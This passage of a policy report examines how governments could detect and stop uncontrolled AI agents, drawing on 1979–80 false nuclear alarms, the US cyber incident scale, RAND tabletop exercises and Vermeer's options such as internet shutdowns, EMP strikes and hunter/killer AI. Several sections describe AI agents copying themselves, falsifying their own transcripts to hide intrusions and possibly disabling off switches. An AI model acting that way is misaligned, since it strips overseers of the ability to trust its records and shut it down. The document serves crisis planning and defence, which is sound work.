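Crisis teams exposed these false alarms mainly by checking them against sources that did not depend on the system that raised the alarm. In June 1980, three command posts received false data, but all of it came from NORAD's faulty equipment, so it counted as only one source. Direct feeds from satellites and radars provided the independent check.

Judging whether an attack made sense was quicker but less reliable. In June 1980, random numbers that changed from one screen to the next looked wrong, and an attack of only five missiles looked wrong to Petrov. But the November 1979 data came from an exercise meant to resemble a Soviet attack, and Wright (2015) writes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the operators saw unmistakable signs of an all-out attack. Petrov's reasoning could also have failed, since a few missiles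 might be an accidental launch or an attempt to kill the leadership before the main attack.

How much an officer could check depended on the time available. SAC worked around this by taking reversible steps immediately. Crews could start their engines within two minutes and shut them down again, but nobody could recall a missile. Odom wanted to keep that distinction and argued in a 1979 memo, published by the National Security Archive (2019), against launching missiles on electronic warning because the warning systems were "just not good enough". The Soviet Union instead dealt with the shortage of time by building a semi-automatic launch system called Perimeter.

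Having more senior people in the conference did not necessarily help. David Aaron, Carter's deputy national security adviser, recalled that when the president took part in a mock missile attack, more than 20 people were on the line and Carter did not know most of them (National Security Archive).

### Good judgement or good luck?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people had correctly evaluated the computers' errors. Brown (1980) went further in *False Missile Alerts*, a memo suggesting answers to public questions, and claimed there was "no chance" that anyone would take an irretrievable step based on ambiguous computer data. The record supports part of this. Officers recognised each false attack within minutes, and nobody had ever called a missile attack conference, so several decisions remained between these alarms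 and a launch.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, disagreed in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He treated the false alarms as accidents that complex, tightly linked systems eventually produce. Jackson applies the same theory to AI. According to the National Security Archive's 2012 summary, Sagan argued that nervous officers might have launched bombers or done something worse if a false alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political crisis. He also thought that officials blamed cheap chips and wrong tapes to avoid admitting that parts of the command system were badly designed.

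The coincidence that worried Sagan was possible. In mid-March 1980, Soviet forces fired missiles from the Kuril Islands during training, and one had a projected path that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980) reports in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that SAC changed its readiness two minutes before the threat assessment conference began, and that the conference ended after five minutes, once the missiles had landed in the Soviet Far East. If the chip had failed that evening, officers would have seen false missiles on one screen and real launches on another, and the check that exposed the June alarms would at first have seemed to confirm an attack.

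The alarms also show the tight links that Sagan described. A message used to test the lines caused the false warning of an attack, and an aircraft took off because of a conference that was meant to calm everyone down. The links could even have extended to Moscow. In 1980, journalists asked whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and put their own forces on alert too. An unnamed US defence official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

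Four alarms are too few to support Brown's claim. Officers with a one-in-four chance of making a serious mistake at each alarm would still get through all four without one about 32 per cent of the time (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32). The risk of a launch was probably much lower, because even a serious mistake by a duty officer would not have launched a missile. But none of the alarms came during a military confrontation between the superpowers, so they are weak evidence of how officers would have judged the same screens during one. In 1985, GAO testified that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Sagan's argument refutes the claim that human judgement had made the system safe, though it doesn't establish that war was near in June 1980.

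### When the machine may have altered the evidence

Officers could recognise the fault so quickly because the broken chip sent different numbers to different posts and did not affect the sensors. An AI agent that can write to the systems it is using, however, might deliberately change the records that would expose it. Some agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified entries in their own transcripts, and Stuxnet showed operators normal readings while it damaged their centrifuges.

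Plausibility is the least useful of the three checks when the suspected threat is a program that can alter records, because the program may produce figures that look right. Petrov could also reason that five missiles were too few to start a war. That reasoning is weaker for five copies of an agent, which may make more copies of themselves.

Independent confirmation still works, but only if the suspect machine cannot access the second source. Two logs on one network may count as a single source, just as three command posts did when they all relied on NORAD's equipment. In 1980, working satellites that detected nothing were strong evidence that there was no attack. A log that shows no sign of intrusion is weaker evidence, because an intruder may have erased the traces.

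More time helps only if investigators can preserve the evidence. During a missile alarm, officers who waited got more sensor data, and eventually the predicted time of impact arrived. An agent that is still running can use that time to change more records. Hart and Goldwater raised a related danger in 1980, when they asked whether officers could have dealt with a real attack that began with stray data. They had no firm answer, but the telephone link that NORAD set up after the June alarms suggests a partial one. An operator who doubts a water plant's readings can phone someone at the site and ask them to check the tank.

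## How would a crisis team assess and stop uncontrolled AI agents?

If water plants, ports and hospitals in several states failed on the same morning, federal officials would have to judge how serious the damage was, find out who or what had caused it, and decide whether to shut anything down. The United States has a written procedure for cyber incidents, but parts of it assume a human attacker. Researchers have rehearsed the harder decisions with former officials, and one researcher has examined what a government could do about AI agents that had already spread around the world.

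### The severity scale and the coordination group

The procedure dates from 2016, when President Barack Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 41. CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), a draft for public comment, explains how agencies would apply it. Agencies rate each incident from 0 to 5. The descriptions of the top two levels below are based on a summary in the trade publication Defense Daily.

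| Level | Expected harm | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 5, emergency | Imminent threat to wide-scale infrastructure services, the national government or American lives | Significant cyber incident: usually the full set of coordinating bodies |
| 4, severe | Significant impact likely on lives, national security, foreign relations or civil liberties | As for level 5 |
| 3, high | Demonstrable harm likely to security, the economy, public health or similar interests | As for level 5 |
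| 2, medium | Harm possible | The plan begins to apply, and some of the bodies may take part |
| 0–1 | Harm unlikely | Below the plan's threshold |

The scale measures harm, so the level doesn't depend on the number of machines or on whether a human attacker is involved. A single agent could cause a level 5 incident, while 1,000 agents confined to a test server could remain at level 0. The July attack on Hugging Face probably belonged below level 3 because the confirmed damage was modest. Officials may also rate related incidents as a group, so many small intrusions by copies of one agent could together count as a significant incident if someone notices that they are related.

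The rating still depends partly on the attacker. CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* (2023) include the character of the actor among the factors in an incident's severity score, and the agency's own analysts judge it. Emergency managers could also misread the numbers, because the scale for physical disasters runs the other way. The *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Annexes* show cyber level 5 beside disaster level 1.

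The White House-led Cyber Response Group sets the rating by consensus among its member agencies. If they disagree, the National Security Council decides. For a significant incident, officials can form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group to direct the response. They must form one if the incident hits infrastructure whose failure could be catastrophic for a region or the country. CISA then helps the victims protect their systems, the Justice Department and the FBI pursue whoever is responsible, and the Director of National Intelligence's office supplies intelligence. On military networks, US Cyber Command both protects the systems and pursues whoever is responsible. Questions these bodies cannot settle go to the National Security Council's Deputies Committee and then to its Principals Committee, where cabinet secretaries and the national security adviser agree on advice for the president.

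This arrangement would cause two problems in an attack through robots or vehicles. The plan covers only the cyber part of an incident, so a separate group would deal with the injured and the damaged buildings. The plan is also voluntary for everyone outside the federal government, and the government usually stays out of a private company's own response. Yet private companies run the leading AI models and would have most of the records of what an agent had done.

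The scale also lacks a trigger for the loss of control itself. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response, and no consensus on the best warning signs. An agent that has evaded its operator but harmed nobody might rate 0 or 1 while its copies are still few and easy to remove. By the time the harm justifies level 3, the copies may be numerous and hard to remove.

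Somani and colleagues recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. They want developers to write and practise escalation procedures, and governments to consider mandatory reporting. But early warning depends largely on the developers' own tests, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use. Anyone can also alter a freely available model without its developer noticing. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology proposes monitoring the danger with "indications and warning", a method in which analysts watch for agreed signs that a threat is developing.

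### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND tested how a Principals Committee might handle uncontrolled AI agents in four exercises over two months, starting in spring 2025. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. Each exercise lasted two hours and required no preparation. Participants played committee members, a facilitator played the national security adviser, and the group had to agree on advice for the president. The scenario was set in the near future, with politics and technology much as they were in 2025.

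In the first turn, a large cyberattack hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption nationwide, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. The intelligence agencies could not say who was responsible. The players discussed military action against suspected states and whether to shut down digital systems.

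The second turn was set a week later. The players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had since spread through digital systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They didn't communicate with anyone, and nobody knew their motives.

RAND's analysts reviewed notes of the discussions and identified seven issues that the players' advice depended on. Most of these issues involved something the players wished the government already had.

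| Issue | What players wanted |
|---|---|
| Who did this, and was China involved? | A fast way to trace an agent's origin or owner and to tell an accident from an attack |
| What similar attacks could follow within days? | Rapid analysis of the weakness used and of where else it exists |
| Which machines can we shut down without shutting them all down? | Knowledge of what is in use, arrangements with manufacturers, off switches and manual backups |
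| Which infrastructure should we unplug? | A list of the most vulnerable systems and a plan for taking them offline safely |
| What would emergency measures do to the economy and society? | Estimates of the side effects |
| How will the public respond? | Tracking of public opinion and prepared messages |
| What do the agents want, and can we communicate with them? | A better understanding of their goals, and the ability to capture and study copies |

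The players had little idea which infrastructure was most at risk, so they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They also wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, ways to deter other states from exploiting the crisis, and a plan to keep developing defensive AI during an attack. In one run, players pointed out that the agents had probably compromised much of the telephone and data network, so the government would need a separate communication system it could trust.

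All four groups wanted to strike back at the agents but did not know how. Their suggestions ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They asked for new rules of engagement because the existing ones were not written for an opponent that operates mainly in computer networks. Two groups also discussed what to tell civilians. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. Many players doubted that the government could respond effectively once the agents had spread as far as they had in the scenario.

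### Why attribution decided the response

The players' advice depended mostly on who or what had caused the attack, because the responses to different culprits were incompatible. If China was responsible, the players regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If uncontrolled agents were responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the agents spread further. A government can hardly mobilise against China while asking it to cooperate closely on network security.

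The choice depends on the cost of each mistake as well as on the evidence. Suppose that a crisis team has narrowed the suspects to China and uncontrolled agents, and puts the probability of China at p. Let M be the cost of mobilising against China when agents were responsible, and C the cost of cooperating with China when China was responsible. Mobilising has the lower expected cost only if

p × C > (1 − p) × M, which means p > M / (M + C).

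An official who considers an unnecessary confrontation with China four times as bad as misplaced trust should be more than 80 per cent sure before advising the team to mobilise, while one who considers the two mistakes equally bad needs to be only more than 50 per cent sure. If both were 65 per cent sure, they would give the president opposite advice based on the same intelligence.

Finding the answer may take longer than a week. Hugging Face and OpenAI took nine days to realise that they were investigating the same incident, even though both were willing to talk. A foreign laboratory might refuse to open its records, and a state that had ordered an attack could blame an uncontrolled agent. China would face the same problem if an American company's agents appeared in its networks.

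Attribution was also too slow in another RAND series, seven games held between June 2025 and April 2026 in which the culprit was human. In the scenario, China exploited American anger about AI and job losses, first with propaganda and later with physical attacks on AI infrastructure. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* reports that players struggled to distinguish protest from foreign influence in time to act. Better tools for tracing AI agents would therefore solve only part of the attribution problem.

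Players in the Robot Insurgency exercise also looked for steps that would be right whoever was responsible, which they called "no-regret" responses:

- strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and of military assets such as command and communications systems
- isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised
- preparing plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles

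These steps give officials time, much as Strategic Air Command gained time in 1980 by starting its bombers' engines without launching them. But isolating a data centre that hosts agents could also cut off a hospital's records, and a rival could mistake sudden work on military command systems for preparations to attack. The list of steps would be more useful to officials who had already worked out which data centres they could isolate with little disruption than to officials who first read it during a crisis.

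### What the exercise did not test

The exercise is better evidence of what officials would ask for than of what would work. Of the 50 participants RAND lists, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts, 15 of them junior. All 11 players in the fourth run were officials, compared with one of 12 in the third. Smith and colleagues do not report the officials' views separately, so it is unclear whether experienced officials saw the problem differently from junior analysts.

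The scenario also settled the hardest questions for the players. They learned in the second turn that uncontrolled agents were responsible, so they never had to decide whether to believe such a report. The scenario assumed that the agents had spread worldwide, so it could not show whether a committee would regard ten agents, or one, as a threat to the country. The research team deliberately emphasised loss of control because people often describe the potential harm as very large, while acknowledging that how the risk might appear is unclear. The results therefore do not measure how likely such an attack is.

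Open Philanthropy and the investor Jaan Tallinn, both longtime supporters of research on the dangers of advanced AI, helped fund this work. RAND says donors have no influence on its findings. It has since expanded the series, and *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* draws on 26 games played between June 2025 and February 2026.

### Exercises by governments

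Canada's government considered uncontrolled AI at about the same time, but as a question of long-term policy. On 26 March 2025, the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, held a one-day meeting in Ottawa with about 30 security officials, researchers and industry representatives. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes five futures for 2030. In the mildest, AI stops improving. In another, it becomes advanced enough to make society fragile. In the other three, it greatly exceeds human abilities and is controlled by several actors, by one actor or by nobody.

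The Canadian workshop focused on prevention. For the future in which nobody controls the most capable systems, it mainly proposed international cooperation to stop anyone from building them. Participants also suggested limiting the use of AI in areas such as nuclear launch and critical infrastructure. The RAND players had to respond after prevention had failed, but both groups concluded that rival powers would need to cooperate. Neither group considered a few agents causing a local emergency, which looks like the more immediate problem after the summer of 2026.

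In the US government exercises held in 2026, humans controlled the AI. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* describes an exercise on 27 April that brought 14 technology company executives together with military leaders at the Pentagon. In their scenario, an adversary in the Indo-Pacific used AI to attack army networks faster than human defenders could respond. The army wanted to identify existing AI tools that would help its defenders.

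In July, members of Congress played a war game in which China surrounded Taiwan in the summer of 2027 while cyberattacks hit American ports, railways and utilities. An AI agent prepared for the game simulated the attacks, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security. The players had to decide which networks to defend first and whether moving US forces would deter China or escalate the crisis. They learned early on that intelligence analysts suspected Chinese hackers, so the game gave them little practice in considering an attacker that no government controlled.

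AI companies rehearse such events too. OpenAI says its teams work through a range of scenarios without treating any as inevitable, according to *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), an Axios report republished by Ya Libnan. Executives at several companies are preparing for the political reaction to a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. Many insiders expect a major event within six to twelve months. The executives' plans seem to focus on educating Congress and influencing the laws that would follow, which would do little to help an engineer stop an agent.

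### Shutting down selected systems

The least destructive way to stop an agent is to take away something it needs. Its operator can end its sessions and cancel its credentials, a network provider can block its traffic, and a utility can cut the power to the data centre where it runs. These measures work well if the agent is running in a few known places, and they disrupt only the people who share those systems.

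Players in all four RAND runs wanted targeted shutdowns but thought the government was poorly prepared for them. Officials would need to know which machines were in use and how to reach the companies that built or ran them, including those abroad. An agent that controlled a robot might disable a software off switch, so some players suggested building physical switches into the machines. In two runs, players discussed the security and civil rights problems of putting such switches in many products.

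The nearest thing to a plan is CI Fortify, an initiative CISA launched in May 2026 (Collins, 2026, *CISA Launches CI Fortify Initiative to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*). CISA urges infrastructure operators to prepare to disconnect the computers that control physical equipment from suppliers, telecommunications networks and office systems, and to keep essential services running in isolation. It also advises them to keep backups and practise restoring damaged systems. Disconnecting could put a water plant out of an agent's reach, though it would not remove the agent from anyone else's network. It would work equally well against a foreign intelligence service, so it is close to a no-regret measure for operators who can afford it.

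A shutdown can succeed without reaching every copy. If the reproduction number is R, the outbreak shrinks when defenders prevent more than a fraction 1 − 1/R of new copies. That is more than half at an R of 2 and more than four fifths at an R of 5. Defenders must keep the measures in place until the remaining copies are gone, or the outbreak will start growing again.

Some members of Congress from both parties want to require a kill switch on advanced AI, and parts of the industry agree. But experts quoted in the Axios report doubt that anyone could turn off all AI systems. A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, but it cannot recall one that thousands of people have already downloaded.

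### A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse

If the agents had spread too widely for local measures, the United States might consider options with global reach. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three that the country could conceivably carry out alone and at short notice. Michael Vermeer, who also helped write RAND's account of the exercise, assumes an imminent and catastrophic danger to humanity or the US government, so his analysis does not apply to an ordinary break-in.

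The most destructive option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the ground to wreck the computers on which the agents run. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse that induces high voltages in wires and circuits. The pulse's electric field peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to induce 500 volts in a conductor one centimetre long and possibly destroy the small components attached to it.

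Those computers are among the harder targets to damage. A windowless building with metal walls weakens the field about tenfold, which would cut the 500 volts to 50, and many modern devices have some protection against static electricity. Long cables pick up more energy, so the power grid would probably be damaged more than the data centres. Without electricity the agents would stop, but so would hospitals and water pumps. Agents might also survive a grid failure on backup power or return from stored copies.

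The number of weapons is another obstacle. One explosion produces a field above 75 per cent of the peak over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at this strength would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take

(150,000,000 km² × 0.1) / 100,000 km² = 150 explosions.

The detonations would have to be spaced out to let the atmosphere recover between them. Other nuclear powers would see what looked like the start of a nuclear attack and might retaliate. Vermeer concludes that cutting power to particular data centres or regions would probably be better wherever officials could identify the targets, and that the detonations may not be viable. Even "may not be viable" seems generous, because a country that had destroyed its own grid and provoked a nuclear war would be unable to hunt for surviving copies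 of the AI.

### A global internet shutdown

Cutting off the internet would stop the agents from spreading and coordinating, but they would keep running. Vermeer considers three ways to do this, which a government could combine.

One way to stop uncontrolled AI agents is to interfere with the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to exchange information about which addresses they can reach. If the largest network companies all withdrew their routes at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and no complete list of them exists. Automatic monitoring might also restore the routes.

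Another option is to attack the domain name system, the directory that converts website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers. This is probably the easier option politically, because nine of them have their headquarters in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Existing copies of the directory would keep much of the internet working for about a day, then most lookups would fail. People would notice at once, but a capable agent could store the numerical addresses and carry on.

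Governments could also disconnect the internet's physical links. More than 1,000 exchange points connect networks, and undersea cables carry over 99 per cent of traffic between continents. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and important groups of cables would disrupt most traffic, but private links, satellites and domestic networks would provide other routes.

A partial shutdown could still help by slowing the rate at which agents copy themselves, because models are large. A mid-sized model of 54 gigabytes takes 72 minutes to send at 100 megabits per second, but five days at one megabit per second. Agents could still exchange short messages over slower links, but in an outbreak that grows slowly, the delay in copying might give defenders time to clean the infected machines.

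An internet shutdown would immediately disrupt banks, emergency services, traffic control and industrial plants, as well as the teams trying to find the agents. Any version of the shutdown would at best contain the agents, so people would still have to remove them, perhaps without email or online maps. If the agents later spread again, officials would have to decide whether to repeat the shutdown and the damage it caused.

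### AI tools against AI agents

Vermeer's remaining option is to release specialised AI programs against the agents. One type, which he calls digital vermin, would copy itself onto as many machines as possible and use up their computing power, leaving less for the agents. It could also leave less for the machines' owners, as the Morris worm did. Ideally the vermin would have an off switch, but the agents might find and use it.

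The other type, hunter/killer AI, would search for the agents and delete them. Governments could give it whole data centres to run on, while the agents would have only the computers they could capture. It would need enough freedom to defeat an adaptable opponent, but it would also have to obey its operators, and Vermeer suspects that these requirements may conflict. If it escaped control as well, the crisis team would have to stop both it and the original agents.

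Vermeer considers AI tools more likely to work than the other options, though still highly speculative, and they would do less damage to infrastructure. He suggests using them first, then restricting the internet, and keeping the electromagnetic pulse as a last resort. But he doubts that even this combination would be enough, and concludes that governments should prioritize prevention and advance planning with other countries. His argument is persuasive for an outbreak on the scale he assumes. For a few agents on known machines, the ordinary methods that Hugging Face's staff used are a much better starting point.

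### Legal powers

The law gives a US president more power to respond to an attack by another country than to one by uncontrolled agents. Under section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, the president may close or take over wire communication facilities after proclaiming a state or threat of war. For radio stations, a public peril or other national emergency is enough. Congress wrote these provisions long before the internet, so a court might have to decide how far they apply to it. A Chinese attack would fit the phrase "threat of war" fairly easily, but an attack by agents that had escaped from an American company might not. In either case, the act gives the president no authority over networks abroad. A president could order a nuclear detonation without asking Congress, so the most harmful of Vermeer's options faces the fewest legal obstacles at home.

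The legal basis for releasing hunter/killer AI is also doubtful. In August 2026, President Donald Trump announced that federal law enforcement agencies could work with private companies on offensive cyber operations against foreign attackers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA 2030 Sets Out ‘Aggressive, Anticipatory’ Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026). An uncontrolled agent from an American laboratory may not count as a foreign attacker, and deleting it might require breaking into thousands of innocent people's computers.

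Other powers provide money and information but no way to shut anything down. The homeland security secretary can declare a significant incident for a renewable 120 days, which gives responders access to a special fund if their other resources fall short. A 2022 law will require infrastructure companies to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours, but the rule implementing it was still under White House review on 11 November 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). Until the rule takes effect, many of the companies that would notice an outbreak first have no duty under that law to tell the government. The law that protects companies when they share information voluntarily was due to lapse in early December, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*.

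CISA would also have fewer people to act on the reports. Cuts have affected roughly a third of its staff, according to The Vanguard USA's *CISA 2030 strategy drops all-hazards, orders service review* (2026), which cites the news site Nextgov. In October 2026, the agency said it would give lower priority to "threat-agnostic, all-hazards approaches" and concentrate on the infrastructure whose loss would do the most damage. That focus could still help against uncontrolled agents, because a power network needs protection whoever attacks it. But CISA also promised to "identify, disrupt, and eliminate adversarial access", and responders may not know on the first day of an outbreak whether an adversary is involved.

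## Which earlier technologies were treated as national security matters, and what came of it?

American security law is mostly written to deal with human enemies, who were also the main concern in the technology alarms that shaped it. Since 1946, the US government has treated atomic research, Soviet computing, computer break-ins, encryption and fast processors as matters of national security. It tried to restrict all of them except Soviet computing, which it could only study. Its controls worked best on scarce physical materials and worst on knowledge and software, which people can copy.

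### Atomic knowledge

After American atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, officials in Washington worried that other countries, particularly the Soviet Union, would build their own. They had unusually good evidence for this worry, because every physicist now knew that the weapon worked. But in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Congress acknowledged that nobody could yet tell how civilian atomic energy would affect society, and called it "a field in which unknown factors are involved".

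The U.S. government could try to control either the materials for a nuclear bomb or the knowledge of how to make one. A State Department plan of March 1946 proposed controlling the materials. *Liminal 1946* (2013), a post on historian Alex Wellerstein's nuclear secrecy blog, Restricted Data, compares the plan to the later Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, except that the plan allowed no country to keep nuclear weapons. President Harry Truman disliked the plan, and the Soviet Union did not accept the version the United States proposed at the United Nations.

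In April 1946, a US Senate committee added a strict secrecy clause to the atomic energy bill, which President Truman signed on 1 August. The act moved control of atomic energy from the army to a civilian commission but kept the army's wartime controls on information. *Security Classification of Information*, a history of US secrecy rules, describes it as the first US statute to set up a programme to restrict the spread of information.

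The new category, Restricted Data, included "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", as well as data on producing nuclear fuel and using it for power. According to a Physics World review of Wellerstein's book on the subject, an idea about nuclear weapons could be secret from the moment somebody had it, even if that person had never worked for the government. This reading of the law became known as "born secret".

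The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, three years after the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The law came too late to stop spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who had passed on the American design before Congress voted. Secrecy was also a weak barrier to people working from scratch. Between 1964 and 1967, a US weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and they produced a credible design.

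They could not have produced the plutonium through library research alone. President John F. Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine are believed to have them today. Treaties and alliances partly explain this, but they had time to take effect because the material was hard to obtain.

The secrecy rules strained relations with allies. Britain and Canada had contributed scientists and technology to the wartime project, but the act cut them off from its results, according to *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Britain then built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. In 1979, the US government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb based on unclassified sources. The court dismissed the case as moot, according to *Born secret*, so it never settled whether the government can keep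 secret what a private citizen has worked out independently.

### The Soviet cybernetics scare

In 1948, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener proposed cybernetics as a science of control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea was feedback, in which a system measures the result of its action and corrects it, as a thermostat does. Soviet enthusiasts wanted to apply this to the whole economy. Regional computer centres would collect data from factories and send it over a national network to planners, who would adjust production. The Communist Party's 1961 programme gave cybernetics a crucial role in building communism.

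*The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009), by the historian Slava Gerovitch, describes how Soviet cybernetics alarmed American officials. The CIA set up a special branch to study the danger. On 15 October 1962, its head, John Ford, was briefing Attorney General Robert Kennedy and other officials at the defence secretary's house when news of Soviet missiles in Cuba interrupted him. Five days later, the president's adviser Arthur Schlesinger wrote that self-teaching computers might control whole Soviet industries by 1970. He concluded that if America continued to neglect cybernetics, "we are finished".

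The evidence consisted largely of what Soviet scientists had published about their own plans. The CIA (1964) relied chiefly on open Soviet literature when it judged that Soviet artificial intelligence research was about as advanced as American work and would progress at least as fast. CIA's *Major Developments in the Sovbloc Cybernetics Programs in 1965* (1966) counted more than 100 new computer centres, though the count showed little about what they could do, and suggested that some might join several thousand others in a national network. This report was more careful than the early warnings and acknowledged that the network was still at an early stage.

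Most of them had only one computer and no connection to any other. The Moscow institute responsible for the economic network received its first computer in 1967 and installed it in a local high school because it had no building of its own. It then built its first network by linking that machine to one in Leningrad. When the institute's economists asked the Soviet defence ministry to share a network it was building, the ministry replied, "If we cooperate, neither of us will get any money." *InterNyet* (Gerovitch, 2008) examines how party and government agencies passed such proposals around and kept revising them.

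In November 1962, President Kennedy responded to the alarm by asking his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, for an expert panel. One of its members, the economist Kenneth Arrow, had written earlier that month that the Soviet planning effort was no more than what American corporations were doing. Herbert Simon, a leading researcher in artificial intelligence who worked with the panel, recalled that it had dismissed the CIA's document as a "fairy story". He added that confirming the danger would have secured all the funding his field could use for years. That incentive makes the panel's verdict more credible, although Simon was describing his own honesty decades later.

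The verdict did not end the alarm. The CIA sent another secret report to about 100 officials in February 1964, and in 1967 an Air Force commander warned that Moscow might impose a computerised command system on America. The alarm did little direct harm, because the government had restricted nothing. In 1963 a Pentagon office began to fund American AI research generously, and it later built the network that became the internet. Baltic Worlds does not establish that the scare caused this funding, but it suggests that American cybernetics lost support because officials had come to associate it with communism.

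### WarGames and the NSA

On 4 June 1983, President Ronald Reagan watched the film *WarGames* at Camp David, according to TWZ's *War Games the film that inspired Reagan to take cybersecurity seriously*. In the film, a teenager connects to NORAD's computer from his bedroom and starts what he thinks is a game. The computer does not distinguish its simulation from a real war and tries to launch nuclear missiles.

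According to Kaplan (2016), Reagan summarised the plot of the film WarGames for his advisers and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later, Vessey told him that the problem was much worse than he thought. They were discussing whether somebody could break into sensitive computers. The policy that followed did not address the film's other danger, a machine that pursues a goal its owners never gave it.

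Fifteen months later, Reagan signed directive NSDD-145, the *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984). It warned that foreign nations were already exploiting electronic systems extensively, and that terrorists and criminals could do so too. It made the defence secretary responsible for protecting classified and other sensitive government information. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) became national manager, with authority to approve security standards and examine government networks for weaknesses.

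The film probably sped up this work more than it started it. The directive continued programmes begun under an earlier one, PD-24. The CIA's archive dates a draft, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), to September 1983, less than three months after Reagan's question.

There was strong evidence that civilian agencies were vulnerable, and it pointed mainly to insiders rather than foreign spies. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987) reviews several years of testimony. GAO had examined 25 systems in 17 civilian agencies and found all of them vulnerable to abuse, destruction, error, fraud or waste. Some agencies did not change their passwords regularly. Both the American Bar Association and a government inspector general found that the likeliest culprits were insiders who already had access.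 Better training and supervision would help against them and did not require putting an intelligence agency in charge.

GAO objected to the directive's open-ended scope in 1985. Congressman Jack Brooks complained that the NSA had "a propensity and a tendency to classify everything". Congressman Dan Glickman pointed out that calling a rule a national security directive let the administration avoid public notice and congressional oversight, which is close to what the Copenhagen School means by securitization. William Odom, then the NSA's director, wrote that each agency would decide for itself what counted as sensitive.

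The dispute peaked in October 1986, when the national security adviser, John Poindexter, issued the Systems Security Steering Group's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986). It extended protection to information that concerned "other" government interests besides national security. *Computer Security Act of 1987*, by the privacy group EPIC, describes the policy as extending the NSA's authority to computers outside the government. The House committee reported only a concern that officials could extend it to private contractors. Poindexter's successor withdrew the policy in March 1987, after negotiations with Congress.

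Reagan signed the Computer Security Act in January 1988. It gave the standards institute now called NIST responsibility for unclassified civilian systems and limited the NSA to technical advice. Agencies had to identify their sensitive systems, write security plans and train their staff. In July 1990, President George H. W. Bush signed a revised directive, which the National Security Council (1992) later released in part.

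Congress had moved the work to a civilian agency, but that did not make the computers secure. GAO's *Computer Security* (1990) found that the new planning process had had limited impact. The main loss was probably time, since officials spent more than three years disputing who should set the rules while agencies neglected basic precautions.

### Encryption as a weapon

Until the 1990s, US law treated most encryption products as munitions, so companies needed a State Department licence to export them. The NSA feared that foreign governments would use strong encryption to hide their communications, and the FBI feared that criminals would do the same. Some of their evidence was secret. Most members of a National Research Council committee received classified briefings, and in 1996 the committee concluded that the public could debate the policy without secret information. It also judged that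 wider use of encryption would do more good than harm.

For much of the 1990s, American companies could easily export encryption software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys, and each extra bit doubles the number. In 1995, a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found a 40-bit key in eight days, using computers at his institute and two universities. A 56-bit key would have taken 65,536 times as long on the same machines. Because of the export limit, companies such as Netscape sold a strong version of their software at home and a weak one abroad, which also left Americans less protected when they dealt with foreign customers.

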